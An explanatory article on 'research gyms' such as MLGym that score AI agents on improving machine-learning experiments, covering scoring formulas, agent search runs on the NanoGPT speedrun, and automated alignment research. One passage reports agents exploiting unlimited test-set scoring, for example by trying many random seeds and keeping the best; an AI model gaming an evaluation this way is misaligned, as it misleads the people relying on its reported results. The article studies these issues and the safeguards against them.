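# Research gyms that reward AI agents for improving an experiment's metric

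## How a research gym sets, runs and scores a task

A research gym is a software environment in which an AI agent works on a machine-learning problem. The gym supplies the problem, some data and a working program. It lets the agent change and run the program, and returns a computed score. The agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the code that turns the model's text into commands and feeds the output back so the model can work through many steps. Machine learning suits this arrangement unusually well because its experiments run entirely on a computer and often end in a number, so researchers can use a script to check whether a change helped.

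The word "gym" comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually favours actions that earned more reward. OpenAI Gym, a library from 2016, gave researchers a common interface between such a program and the game or simulator it acts in. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on its maintained successor, describes it as the de facto standard. MLAgentBench later gave language-model agents 13 machine-learning tasks, and *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) took seven more from conference competitions. RE-Bench added a comparison with humans. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compares agents with 61 experts, who made 71 attempts at seven hand-built tasks.

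*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) then made research tasks available through the Gym interface. A group from Meta and four universities released the system in February 2025. It is a good worked example because the paper documents nearly every setting, including a few that change how one should read the scores.

### Some machine-learning terms

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training shows the model examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on those examples. Whoever runs the training also chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings that can be changed without inventing a new method. One example is the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is.

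A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers compare versions of a model on validation data, which they keep out of training. But when they reuse the same validation data for many comparisons, luck affects which version they choose. If they compare fifty versions, the one with the best validation score wins partly because it happens to suit those particular examples. Careful researchers therefore finish with a held-out test, on data that played no part in any earlier decision.

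### What a task consists of

One can write a gym task as a tuple $(p, D, c_0, E)$, where $p$ is the problem statement, $D$ the data, $c_0$ the starting code, and $E$ an evaluation procedure that takes the artifact $a$ the agent submits and returns one number, the task metric $E(a)$. Each task also specifies whether the metric should go up, like accuracy, or down, like loss and running time. Running $c_0$ unchanged produces an artifact $a_0$, whose score $E(a_0)$ is the baseline. The agent must find an artifact that scores better than $a_0$ within a budget of steps and computing time. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which uses MLGym as a benchmark, describes its tasks in much the same terms: a task-specific evaluator produces a scalar to maximise or minimise, and an agent passes if it beats the baseline.

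In MLGym, a configuration file specifies all of this. The starting code is optional, and a designer can make a task harder by leaving it out or planting bugs in it. The evaluation procedure is a script, and the artifact can be anything a script can examine. For image classification, the agent submits a file of predictions. For a reinforcement-learning task, it submits a set of trained models, one for each of several random seeds, and the script averages their reward over many rounds of the game. For a game-theory task, it submits a Python file containing a strategy. MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle data-science competitions, accepts only a table of predictions, so an agent cannot submit a strategy or an algorithm.

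MLGym's benchmark has 13 tasks. The last column below gives the best score that any of five language models reached, with four runs per model.

| Task | What the agent has to improve | Task metric | Baseline | Best of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | a regression on features of houses | R² | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | a classifier of small photographs | accuracy | 0.497 | 0.895 |
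| Fashion-MNIST | a classifier of clothing images | accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 |
| MS-COCO | an image captioner | BLEU (overlap with reference captions) | 0.279 | 0.298 |
| MNLI | a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another | accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 |
| FineWeb | the training of a small language model | loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 |
| MetaMaze | a program that finds its way through a maze | average return | 15.7 | 48.6 |
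| Mountain Car | a program that drives a car up a steep hill | average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 |
| Breakout | a program that plays a small arcade game | average score | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| 3-SAT | a rule for picking variables in a logic solver | seconds (lower is better) | 16.2 | 13.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | a strategy for 20 repeated rounds | average reward | 2.372 | 2.632 |
| Battle of the Sexes | a strategy for 20 repeated rounds | average reward | 1.023 | 1.444 |
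| Colonel Blotto | a division of troops between battlefields | average reward | −0.248 | 0.576 |

The agent's job differs considerably across these tasks. In the captioning task, it must design a model architecture and a training setup. In the MNLI task, it starts from the pre-trained model BERT and is told to find good hyperparameters and a fine-tuning strategy. In the last three tasks, the agent may read the code of the opponent it will face. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that these games therefore measure how well a model understands code and exploits a known opponent, rather than how well it applies game theory.

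Nathani and colleagues call the whole set open-ended, by which they mean that researchers have not fully solved the problems and that many solutions are possible. The question and the standard of success are fixed all the same. The paper is candid about how much research this amounts to, and offers a scale of six capability levels:

- Level 0: the agent reproduces a published paper, with or without access to its code.
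- Level 1: the agent starts from working code that falls short of the state of the art, and improves its score on a benchmark.
- Level 2: the agent matches the best known result on a benchmark, using only a task description and the literature from before that result.
- Level 3: the agent finds a new method that sets the best result on several benchmarks and merits publication at a top conference.
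- Level 4: the agent picks out the important questions itself, and its work merits an oral presentation or a best-paper award.
- Level 5: the agent pursues its own agenda for weeks, months or years, with breakthroughs on the scale of a Nobel or Turing prize.

MLGym's benchmark addresses only Level 1. A script can check whether an agent has reached Level 1 or Level 2, but the definitions of Level 3 and above depend on what conference reviewers and prize committees would think. *ResearchGym* (2026), a later gym, is closer to Level 2. Its developers took the repositories of five conference papers, kept the data, baselines and evaluation code, and removed each paper's proposed method.

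### One episode, step by step

An episode is one run of an agent on one task. In the CIFAR-10 task, for example, the agent has to improve a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes and gets about half of them right.

Before the first step, the environment starts a container, which is an isolated virtual computer, and copies the data and starting code into it. The agent works under an ordinary user account that can read the data and the evaluation script but cannot alter them, which prevents the crudest ways of raising a score. The scaffold then sends the model a prompt that describes the task and the tools and includes the instruction to "achieve the best possible score, not just to submit your first working solution". At each step, the model replies with a short discussion and exactly one command. The environment runs the command and returns the output.

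A typical run goes roughly like this:

1. The agent lists the files in its directory and opens the baseline script.
2. It edits the script, say by adding layers to the network or by changing the learning rate.
3. It runs the script and reads the training log. The environment cuts off any training run after 30 minutes, so the agent cannot win just by training a much larger model. The script ends by writing its prediction for every test image to a file.
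4. It issues the command `validate`. The evaluation script reads the file and returns an accuracy, perhaps 0.71 against the baseline's 0.497.
5. It keeps the change or undoes it, and goes back to editing.
6. It issues the command `submit`, which scores the current state of the work and ends the episode. If 50 steps pass without a submission, the environment submits whatever is there.

Hill-climbing means keeping a change only if it improves the score, then changing the result again. The agents' command counts are consistent with this method. Across all runs in the paper, the agents issued 3,708 editing commands, 1,458 commands that ran Python programs, 1,066 validations and only 11 searches through files. A CIFAR-10 run took four hours on average.

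The scaffold shows the model only the five most recent exchanges, so by step 20 the agent can no longer see a result from step 10 unless it saved that result to a file. Nathani and colleagues built a memory tool to address this, and another tool to search the scientific literature, but the agents in their reported experiments had neither.

Despite its name, `validate` returns the score on the test set, and the agent may call it as often as its steps allow. MLGym therefore has no held-out test in the strict sense, because the agent can check the score used in the results throughout the run. This hardly matters for the CIFAR-10 result. The agents validated about four times per run on average, and chance moves an accuracy of 0.9 on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images by only around 0.003, while the measured gain is 0.398. It would matter far more in a search over thousands of candidates, where the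 best ones differ only slightly. Newer designs avoid the problem. In a benchmark from Bespoke Labs, the agent sees only validation scores, and the main evaluation metric comes from a hidden test whose results never reach the agent. The benchmark's plots show the hidden score dropping at some points where the validation score still rises.

### Three uses of the same environment

MLGym keeps the agent and the environment in separate pieces of code. The environment accepts a command and returns an observation, and it works the same way regardless of which model or scaffold produced the command. Researchers can therefore swap models within one scaffold, use their own scaffold, or connect the environment to a training algorithm. MLGym uses the Gym interface to support that last option.

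Gyms are most often used to test a fixed model. Researchers run the agent a few times on each task, without changing the model's weights, and report the scores. These scores measure the model, and the solutions themselves, such as another CIFAR-10 classifier, are of little interest. All the experiments in the MLGym paper test models this way.

A gym can also be used to search for a good solution. The model's weights again stay fixed, but the goal is now the solution itself, so many failed attempts are acceptable if one succeeds and the computing bill is affordable. The simplest search method is hill-climbing. Evolutionary search produces many candidates, keeps the best scorers and asks the model for variants of them. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) study this general kind of search on MLE-bench in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*.

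Researchers can instead train the model, using the score or some function of it as the reward. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's weights so that it proposes more of what scored well. If the reward comes from running the proposed experiment rather than judging a description of it, it is called an execution reward. Developers will presumably want to use the trained model on problems outside the gym. The MLGym paper offers its environment for such training but trains no model. *ML-AutoResearch* later trained agents on automatically generated tasks.

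If the score is faulty, a test gives a wrong measure of how good a model is. A search accepts a bad solution, but a person can still inspect it and throw it away. In training, the fault changes the model's weights, and so affects everything the model proposes afterwards.

### Adding up scores across tasks

Each task in MLGym has its own unit, such as accuracy, seconds or game score. An average of the raw scores would mostly reflect whichever unit produces the largest numbers. Averaging ranks avoids that but discards the size of the differences, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Nathani and colleagues instead use performance profiles, which Dolan and Moré introduced in 2002 to compare optimisation software.

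Let $T$ be the set of tasks and $M$ the set of methods, where a method is a model together with its scaffold. Write $\ell_{t,m}$ for the score of method $m$ on task $t$, and suppose for now that lower is better. The performance ratio compares each method with the best method on that task:

$$r_{t,m} = \frac{\ell_{t,m}}{\min\{\ell_{t,m'} : m' \in M\}}$$

Where higher is better, the ratio is upside down, with the best score on top and the method's own score underneath. Either way the best method has a ratio of 1 and the others have larger ones. The performance profile of $m$ is then the share of tasks on which it comes within a given distance $\tau$ of the best:

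$$\rho_m(\tau) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\bigl|\{t \in T : \log_{10} r_{t,m} \le \tau\}\bigr|$$

This is a staircase that climbs from left to right and ends at 1. A strong method starts high and climbs early. To get a single number, Nathani and colleagues take the area under the performance profile, or AUP:

$$\text{AUP}_m = \int_{1}^{\tau_{\max}} \rho_m(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the smallest $\tau$ at which every method's profile has reached 1. An agent that produces no valid solution, or fails to beat the baseline, counts as infeasible on that task, and MLGym assigns it the baseline's ratio times 1.05.

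The lower limit of 1 in the printed integral looks like a mistake for 0. In the version of the measure that MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* uses for training algorithms, $\tau$ is a multiple of the fastest time, so its best possible value is 1. MLGym takes the logarithm of that multiple, so the best possible value becomes 0. The reported results also support a lower limit of 0. When the integral runs from 0 to about 1.2, where the plotted curves end, the published scores reproduce all five of the paper's AUP values for best attempts to within 0.002, whereas starting at 1 gives values far from all five.

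Here is a small invented example with two agents and three tasks.

| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Loss (lower is better) | Seconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Agent A | 0.90 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 4.0 | 25 |

A has the highest accuracy, and B's ratio is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. B has the lowest loss, and A's ratio is 5.0/4.0 = 1.25. A is the fastest. B is slower than the baseline and therefore infeasible, so its ratio is the baseline's ratio, 20/10 = 2, times 1.05, or 2.1.

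In logarithms, A stands at 0, 0.097 and 0 on the three tasks, and B at 0.176, 0 and 0.322. A's profile therefore starts at 2/3 and reaches 1 at $\tau$ = 0.097. B's profile starts at 1/3, rises to 2/3 at 0.176 and reaches 1 only at 0.322, which is therefore $\tau_{\max}$. The areas are

$$\text{AUP}_A = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.097) + 1\,(0.322 - 0.097) \approx 0.290$$

$$\text{AUP}_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.176) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.322 - 0.176) \approx 0.156$$

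and A wins.

There is a shorter route to the same numbers. Each task adds a strip of height $1/|T|$ that begins at $\log_{10} r_{t,m}$ and runs to $\tau_{\max}$. Adding up the strips gives

$$\text{AUP}_m = \tau_{\max} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log_{10} r_{t,m}$$

AUP is a constant minus the method's average shortfall from the best score, on a logarithmic scale. The score is relative, so adding a strong competitor lowers everyone else's. The sizes of individual ratios also matter, which causes trouble when a score can cross zero. According to the documentation for *performance profiles* in the software package evaluma, all scores must be strictly positive. Colonel Blotto, where the baseline scores −0.248, does not guarantee this. In the 2025 experiments every model finished above zero, but some only just. A score of 0.043 against the best score of 0.576 gives a ratio of 13, while the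 widest gap between models on CIFAR-10 is a ratio of 1.6. Blotto is only one toy game, but it makes up about 40% to 60% of the total shortfall for four of the five models (the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the best Blotto score).

### What five models achieved in 2025

Nathani and colleagues ran each model four times on each task and reported two AUP scores, one for the best attempt and one for the best submission. The best attempt is the best result that any `validate` call returned during the four runs. The best submission is the best of the four results that the agents handed in. The difference shows whether an agent can return to its best work after later experiments go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to do so on image captioning, where its best attempt scored 0.298, the highest of any model, but its best submission scored 0.125, less than half the baseline.

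| Model | AUP, best submission | AUP, best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.176 | 1.150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.135 | 1.142 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.125 | 1.140 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.039 | 1.015 |
| GPT-4o | 1.029 | 1.000 |

These results are from early 2025, and newer models have long since replaced all five. OpenAI's o1-preview came first on both measures. Three models have a higher AUP for submissions than for attempts, although none of them submitted anything better than its best attempt. This happens because AUP compares each model with the best score on each task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to submit its best Blotto strategy, the top score on that task fell from 0.576 to 0.247, so the other models got closer to the top score without improving.

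Nathani and colleagues' paper singles out Gemini 1.5 Pro for value, and their project page reports that it reached 99% of o1-preview's AUP while being nine times cheaper. That figure is for best attempts, and it falls to 96% for best submissions. Neither percentage means very much, because every AUP contains the same constant of about 1.2, and even GPT-4o in last place gets 87%. A more informative comparison, derived from the AUP formula, is the geometric mean of ratios across tasks, by which Gemini trailed o1-preview by about 2% on attempts and about 12% on submissions. The cost gap may well have been wider than ninefold. The average token counts and prices in the paper's appendix work out at roughly $9.18 for o1-preview and $0.36 for Gemini, a factor of 25.

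Many failures had little to do with research. Evaluation errors, which usually mean the submission file was missing or in the wrong format, made up 75% of the errors that ended a run. Llama 3.1 never produced a valid solution to the language-modelling task, and GPT-4o never produced one for Breakout. Runs failed most often on language modelling and on the three reinforcement-learning tasks, where the code is more complicated.

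Nathani and colleagues report that the models improved on the baselines "usually by finding better hyperparameters", and did not come up with new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures. Later work has had to address this finding. They also write that the models did not produce substantial improvements, which is consistent with a jump in accuracy from 0.497 to 0.895 only if the jump is measured against what the field already knows how to do, rather than against a deliberately simple baseline.

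The paper counts commands and errors but not each kind of edit, so the finding about hyperparameters rests on the researchers' reading of what the agents did. The set-up also encouraged hyperparameter changes. The agents had 50 steps, a cap on training time, a memory of five exchanges and no access to the literature, and at least one task explicitly asked for better hyperparameters. Under those conditions, adjusting the learning rate and moving on is quite sensible, and the score rewards it.

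## The case that a measurable score can drive much of AI research

Nathani and colleagues found in 2025 that their agents beat the baselines mostly by tuning hyperparameters. Some people who expect a great deal from research gyms could accept that finding quite happily, because they think most AI research is not much grander than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026 from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out this view at length, and people who build automated researchers have argued for parts of it. Put together, the argument has four premises:

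1. Most progress in AI consists of small, measurable gains. Anthropic writes that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, "arrive years apart". In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
2. The experiments run entirely on computers, so a laboratory can buy more of them. Anthropic calls large-scale progress "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments can run at once and how quickly the results come back.
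3. A score lets many agents try many ideas without a human judging each one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), call such problems "outcome-gradable". They consider it debatable whether agents need research taste, meaning a feel for which ideas will work, or just enough diversity. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement of that work, suggests that agents might "brute force" their way to what a researcher with excellent taste would have found.
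4. The gains add up, and some of them improve the systems that look for the next gains. At the far end is what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. On a much smaller scale, the company Weco has built AIDE2, which searches for improvements to an automated experiment loop.

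The first premise needs more support than Anthropic's essay gives it. The essay argues that most progress is incremental, but incremental work isn't always measurable. For example, deciding which of two conflicting results to trust is incremental work that no script can score. The other premises are easier to test, and several groups have now run agents on scored problems for days or weeks.

### Keeping whatever scores better

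Much of this work follows the same basic pattern as AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that uses evolutionary search to improve computer programs. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve as keeping several separate populations in the style of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that saves the best candidate of each kind as well as the best overall. An unusual program with a mediocre score can therefore still be used to produce new ones. People choose the problem and supply the evaluator, so they decide in advance what counts as better. AlphaEvolve's developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, and outsiders have since written an open-source version, OpenEvolve, from the public description.

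Later systems still propose and score candidates but often drop the populations. Wen and colleagues prefer to let the agent decide what to try next because it can find out why an idea scored badly. If the training run became unstable, for example, an agent that reads the training log can fix a hyperparameter and run it again, whereas a search that uses only the score may abandon the whole direction.

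In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch, a very simple system of this kind. According to Garry's List, only three of its files matter: one that stays fixed, a training script of about 630 lines that the agent may edit, and a plain-text document in which a human tells the agent how to do the research. The agent works all night, testing each edit by training a small language model for a fixed five minutes and keeping only the edits that improve the score.

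Like MLGym's cap on training time, the five-minute limit stops the agent from winning just by making the network larger. It also means the agent looks for what works best in five minutes on one particular GPU (the kind of chip that trains these models), which may not work best in a long run.

Karpathy also tried a longer search, which ran 700 experiments in two days according to Verdent, a software vendor relaying coverage by VentureBeat. At five minutes each, a single GPU could fit only 576 experiments into two days, so this search presumably used a different set-up from the released one. The agent combined 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is an 11% reduction, or about 0.6% per improvement, and roughly 97% of the experiments contributed nothing to it. A human researcher might well have given up, but an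 agent can fail hundreds of times overnight at little cost. The blog VibeCodeHQ adds that the agent found its changes on a 12-layer model and that all of them also helped on a 24-layer model.

Karpathy chose the problem and the metric and reported the result himself. These accounts of it are second-hand and include no human comparison. Zou and colleagues tested the Autoresearch strategy independently, on other problems. They ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same language model (GPT-5.4) and code editor, with 100 experiments per run and a held-out test at the end. On a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores, Autoresearch improved on the baselines by 0.192 on average. The leading agent, a much more elaborate tree search that keeps several lines of work open, improved on them by 0.193, and OpenEvolve ranked in the middle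 of the six.

So a simple loop can make substantial progress on scored tasks. Zou and colleagues found that it works best on tasks where many small edits help, and that it stalls when few do. Their own agent, which starts with hill-climbing and switches to a broader search once progress stops, beat all six.

### Ten thousand runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026) considers such leaderboards especially useful for judging agents when the task resembles real AI research and past records give a rough idea of how much human work went into them. As of April 2026, METR counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents.

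Keller Jordan, who created the competition, later added a track that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that turns measured error into changes to the weights), its schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. In *the era of (auto) research*, Elie Bakouch (2026) calls this track a bit more like research than the original, because contestants look for the best method however long it takes to run. Bakouch works at Prime Intellect, a company that wants to train models for autonomous research.

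Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the company let two agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, work on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Jordan's reference optimiser needs 3,500 steps. The best public record at the start was 3,225 steps, according to *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, Prime Intellect's archive of the runs.

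| Stage of the search | Codex, best steps | Claude Code, best steps |
|---|---|---|
| First run, before the agents exchanged notes | 3,296 | 3,100 |
| Run in which every idea had to pass a novelty check | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second run | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Third run | 2,950 | 2,930 |

Claude Code passed the human record in the first run. Human contestants then overtook both agents with 2,990 steps, and in the third run both agents overtook the humans again. The final lead is 60 steps, or 2%.

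The agents had help, however. They could read the competition's public submissions, and one of these supplied a central part of the 2,930-step solution, an optimiser change called Contra-Muon. Claude Code found it only because a restart prompted it to check the public repository again. Prime Intellect concludes that agents are very good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining methods, but need new human records to keep improving. Its staff also intervened about 100 times. Most of the time they were just checking what an agent was doing, but one early correction mattered a lot: staff had to explain that the goal was to beat each new record, not just the 3,500-step reference.

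In August 2026 Prime Intellect removed the agents' internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200s, some lasting more than a week. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better result existed. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the claimed human record of 2,600. Claude Opus 5 came next with 2,920. The rankings of models with similar scores mean little, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and the company continued only the most promising run of each model.

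Prime Intellect reports that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the better models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results on several random seeds, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed components that no longer helped. This supports the argument from measurability, since it means an agent can gain 564 steps through careful experiments with known ideas. Researchers had to come up with those ideas first, though, and similar ones were already in the literature when the models were trained. Prime Intellect also cites a less favourable test by the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days on comparable hardware and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

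Jordan, rather than Prime Intellect, chose this problem and its metric, which makes it harder to suspect that the company picked a task to suit its agents. Prime Intellect checked the August results itself. A script that the agents could not change trained each claimed record eight times on fixed seeds and required an average loss slightly below the official target, so that a false claim would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. The company has published the logs and code of both searches.

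Anthropic uses a similar task internally. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

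The change over eleven months is striking, and it was measured by repeating the same test. But the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, and the human estimate only covers reaching a speed-up of 4, so we can't tell from these two figures how long a person would take to reach 52. Anthropic chose the task, set the metric and reported the scores, and its essay cites no outside check. The test is also about as favourable to agents as a research task can be, since running time is easy to measure and a correctness check catches most ways of cheating.

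### Alignment problems with a score

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it has no obvious metric. Wen and colleagues chose a problem that has one, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The researchers want the strong model to end up better than its teacher.

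Let $w$ be the weak teacher's score, $c$ the score of the strong model after training on correct answers, and $s$ its score after training with the method under test. The metric is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did only as well as its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had seen the correct answers. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and a strong model that had seen the correct answers scored 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

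Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat dataset, where the model must predict which of two replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The human baseline is a fairly weak comparison, because the humans tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent their own.

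Some of the agents' methods are ordinary. One trains the strong model first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and recovers 0.68 of the gap. A different method, which Wen and colleagues call alien, uses the strong model's internal representations to keep only the examples whose teacher label is consistent with the labels of similar examples, and recovers 0.75.

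The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was in effect a validation set. Some agents exploited this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. On held-out datasets, which give a fairer test, Anthropic reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half that. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

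One method was also tested in Anthropic's production training system, where it produced no significant improvement. The announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best result of 0.97. If the report is right, the production failure is weaker evidence about the 0.97 result than the announcement implies.

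In its June essay, Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played in this project. That role included choosing the problem, the metric, the models and the data, and giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost triple the human baseline. Anthropic has released the code and data, so outsiders can repeat the experiment.

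### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

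Three to five public benchmarks measure each failure. On benchmark $b$, with a perfect score of 1, the score is the share of the remaining distance that a method closes:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero unless a method improves every benchmark. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third therefore scores zero. This stops agents from scoring well by fixing a failure only in the form that one benchmark tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

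According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the check on general abilities was fairly loose. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that at these sample sizes the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that ability is unchanged.

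For a human comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas. Each researcher had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. The geometric mean makes one-shot submissions even riskier, because a bad result on a single benchmark wipes out the score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

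In Anthropic's deception results, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on the comparison used. In its chart, agents close 85% of the gap and humans close 20%. The 85% is the agents' average final result over several searches, and the 20% is the average over six researchers' proposals. When Anthropic compares the best agent result with the best human one, the agents' method is only 20% ahead.

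The cost comparison is more secure and matters for the second premise. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, before paying for GPUs, while one researcher working for the full eight hours would cost $1,200. A laboratory can have an agent team propose and test about 150 ideas for the price of one carefully considered idea from a researcher.

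Chen and colleagues also started 30 searches from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Current agents may therefore not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to begin on problems that already have good benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues had picked the failures, validated the benchmarks by hand and selected target models with plenty of room to improve. Anthropic has published the agent software, so others can run the same kind of search.

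A last experiment concerns the fourth premise, that AI systems can help improve their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best dataset closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it had been raising its score on this same kind of audit throughout.

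### How much research can have a score

The case depends most on the further premise that enough of the important research can be scored. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, classify AlphaEvolve, Autoresearch, the NanoGPT search and the weak-to-strong researcher as work on automatically verifiable tasks. They object that agents cannot use hill-climbing to choose hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question.

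Anthropic says it deliberately chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is "unusually well-suited to automation", and concedes that most alignment problems are less neat. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. Chen and colleagues add that some alignment failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each measurement slow.

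A more ambitious reply is that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, researchers could use it to train models to judge work that has no clear score, and automation could spread from there. The methods found so far carry over too unevenly for that. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) also argues that agents must learn to do such hard-to-supervise work reliably, and that the leading ways of teaching them face new difficulties when applied to alignment research.

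A formula from parallel computing, Amdahl's law, makes it clear why the scorable share matters so much. Let $f$ be the fraction of researchers' time that goes into work with a usable score, and suppose agents do that part $s$ times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

If half the work has a score and agents do that half 50 times faster, research goes about twice as fast, and the limit with infinitely fast agents is exactly twice. If 95% has a score, the same agents make research about 14 times faster, with a limit of 20. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which would allow a speed-up of more than ten times if everything else could be scored. The formula is crude, because researchers would probably shift towards whatever kind of work had become faster. The demonstrations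 provide evidence about $s$, the speed-up on scored work, but not about $f$, the share of work that has a score, because people had already picked problems with a score before the agents started.

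## The case that a score leaves out what makes research valuable

Even when a research problem has a usable score, the score may measure only part of what makes the work worth doing. This objection predates research gyms, as machine-learning researchers have long complained that conferences favour whoever has the highest score. In *Position*, which argues for publishing negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) repeat a question from 2012: "what is the field's objective function?" A gym's designer has to answer that question, because the agent will work towards whatever objective the designer sets.

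### What reviewers look for

A research contribution is, roughly, something that changes what other researchers know or can do. Nobody has a formula for this, but conferences must decide which papers qualify, and their reviewer instructions are about the closest thing to a working definition. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, names four criteria. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), reviewers rated each from 1 to 4 and then gave the paper an overall score from 1 to 6.

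| Criterion | What reviewers ask | What a task metric registers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Do sound methods and evidence support the claims? | How well the submitted artifact performs, but not whether it supports a wider claim |
| Clarity | Is the paper well organised and informative? | Nothing |
| Significance | Will others build on the work? Does it handle a difficult task better than before? | The gain over the baseline, which matters most if the baseline is the best earlier work |
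| Originality | Does the work offer new insights, tasks, framings, metrics or methods? | Nothing |

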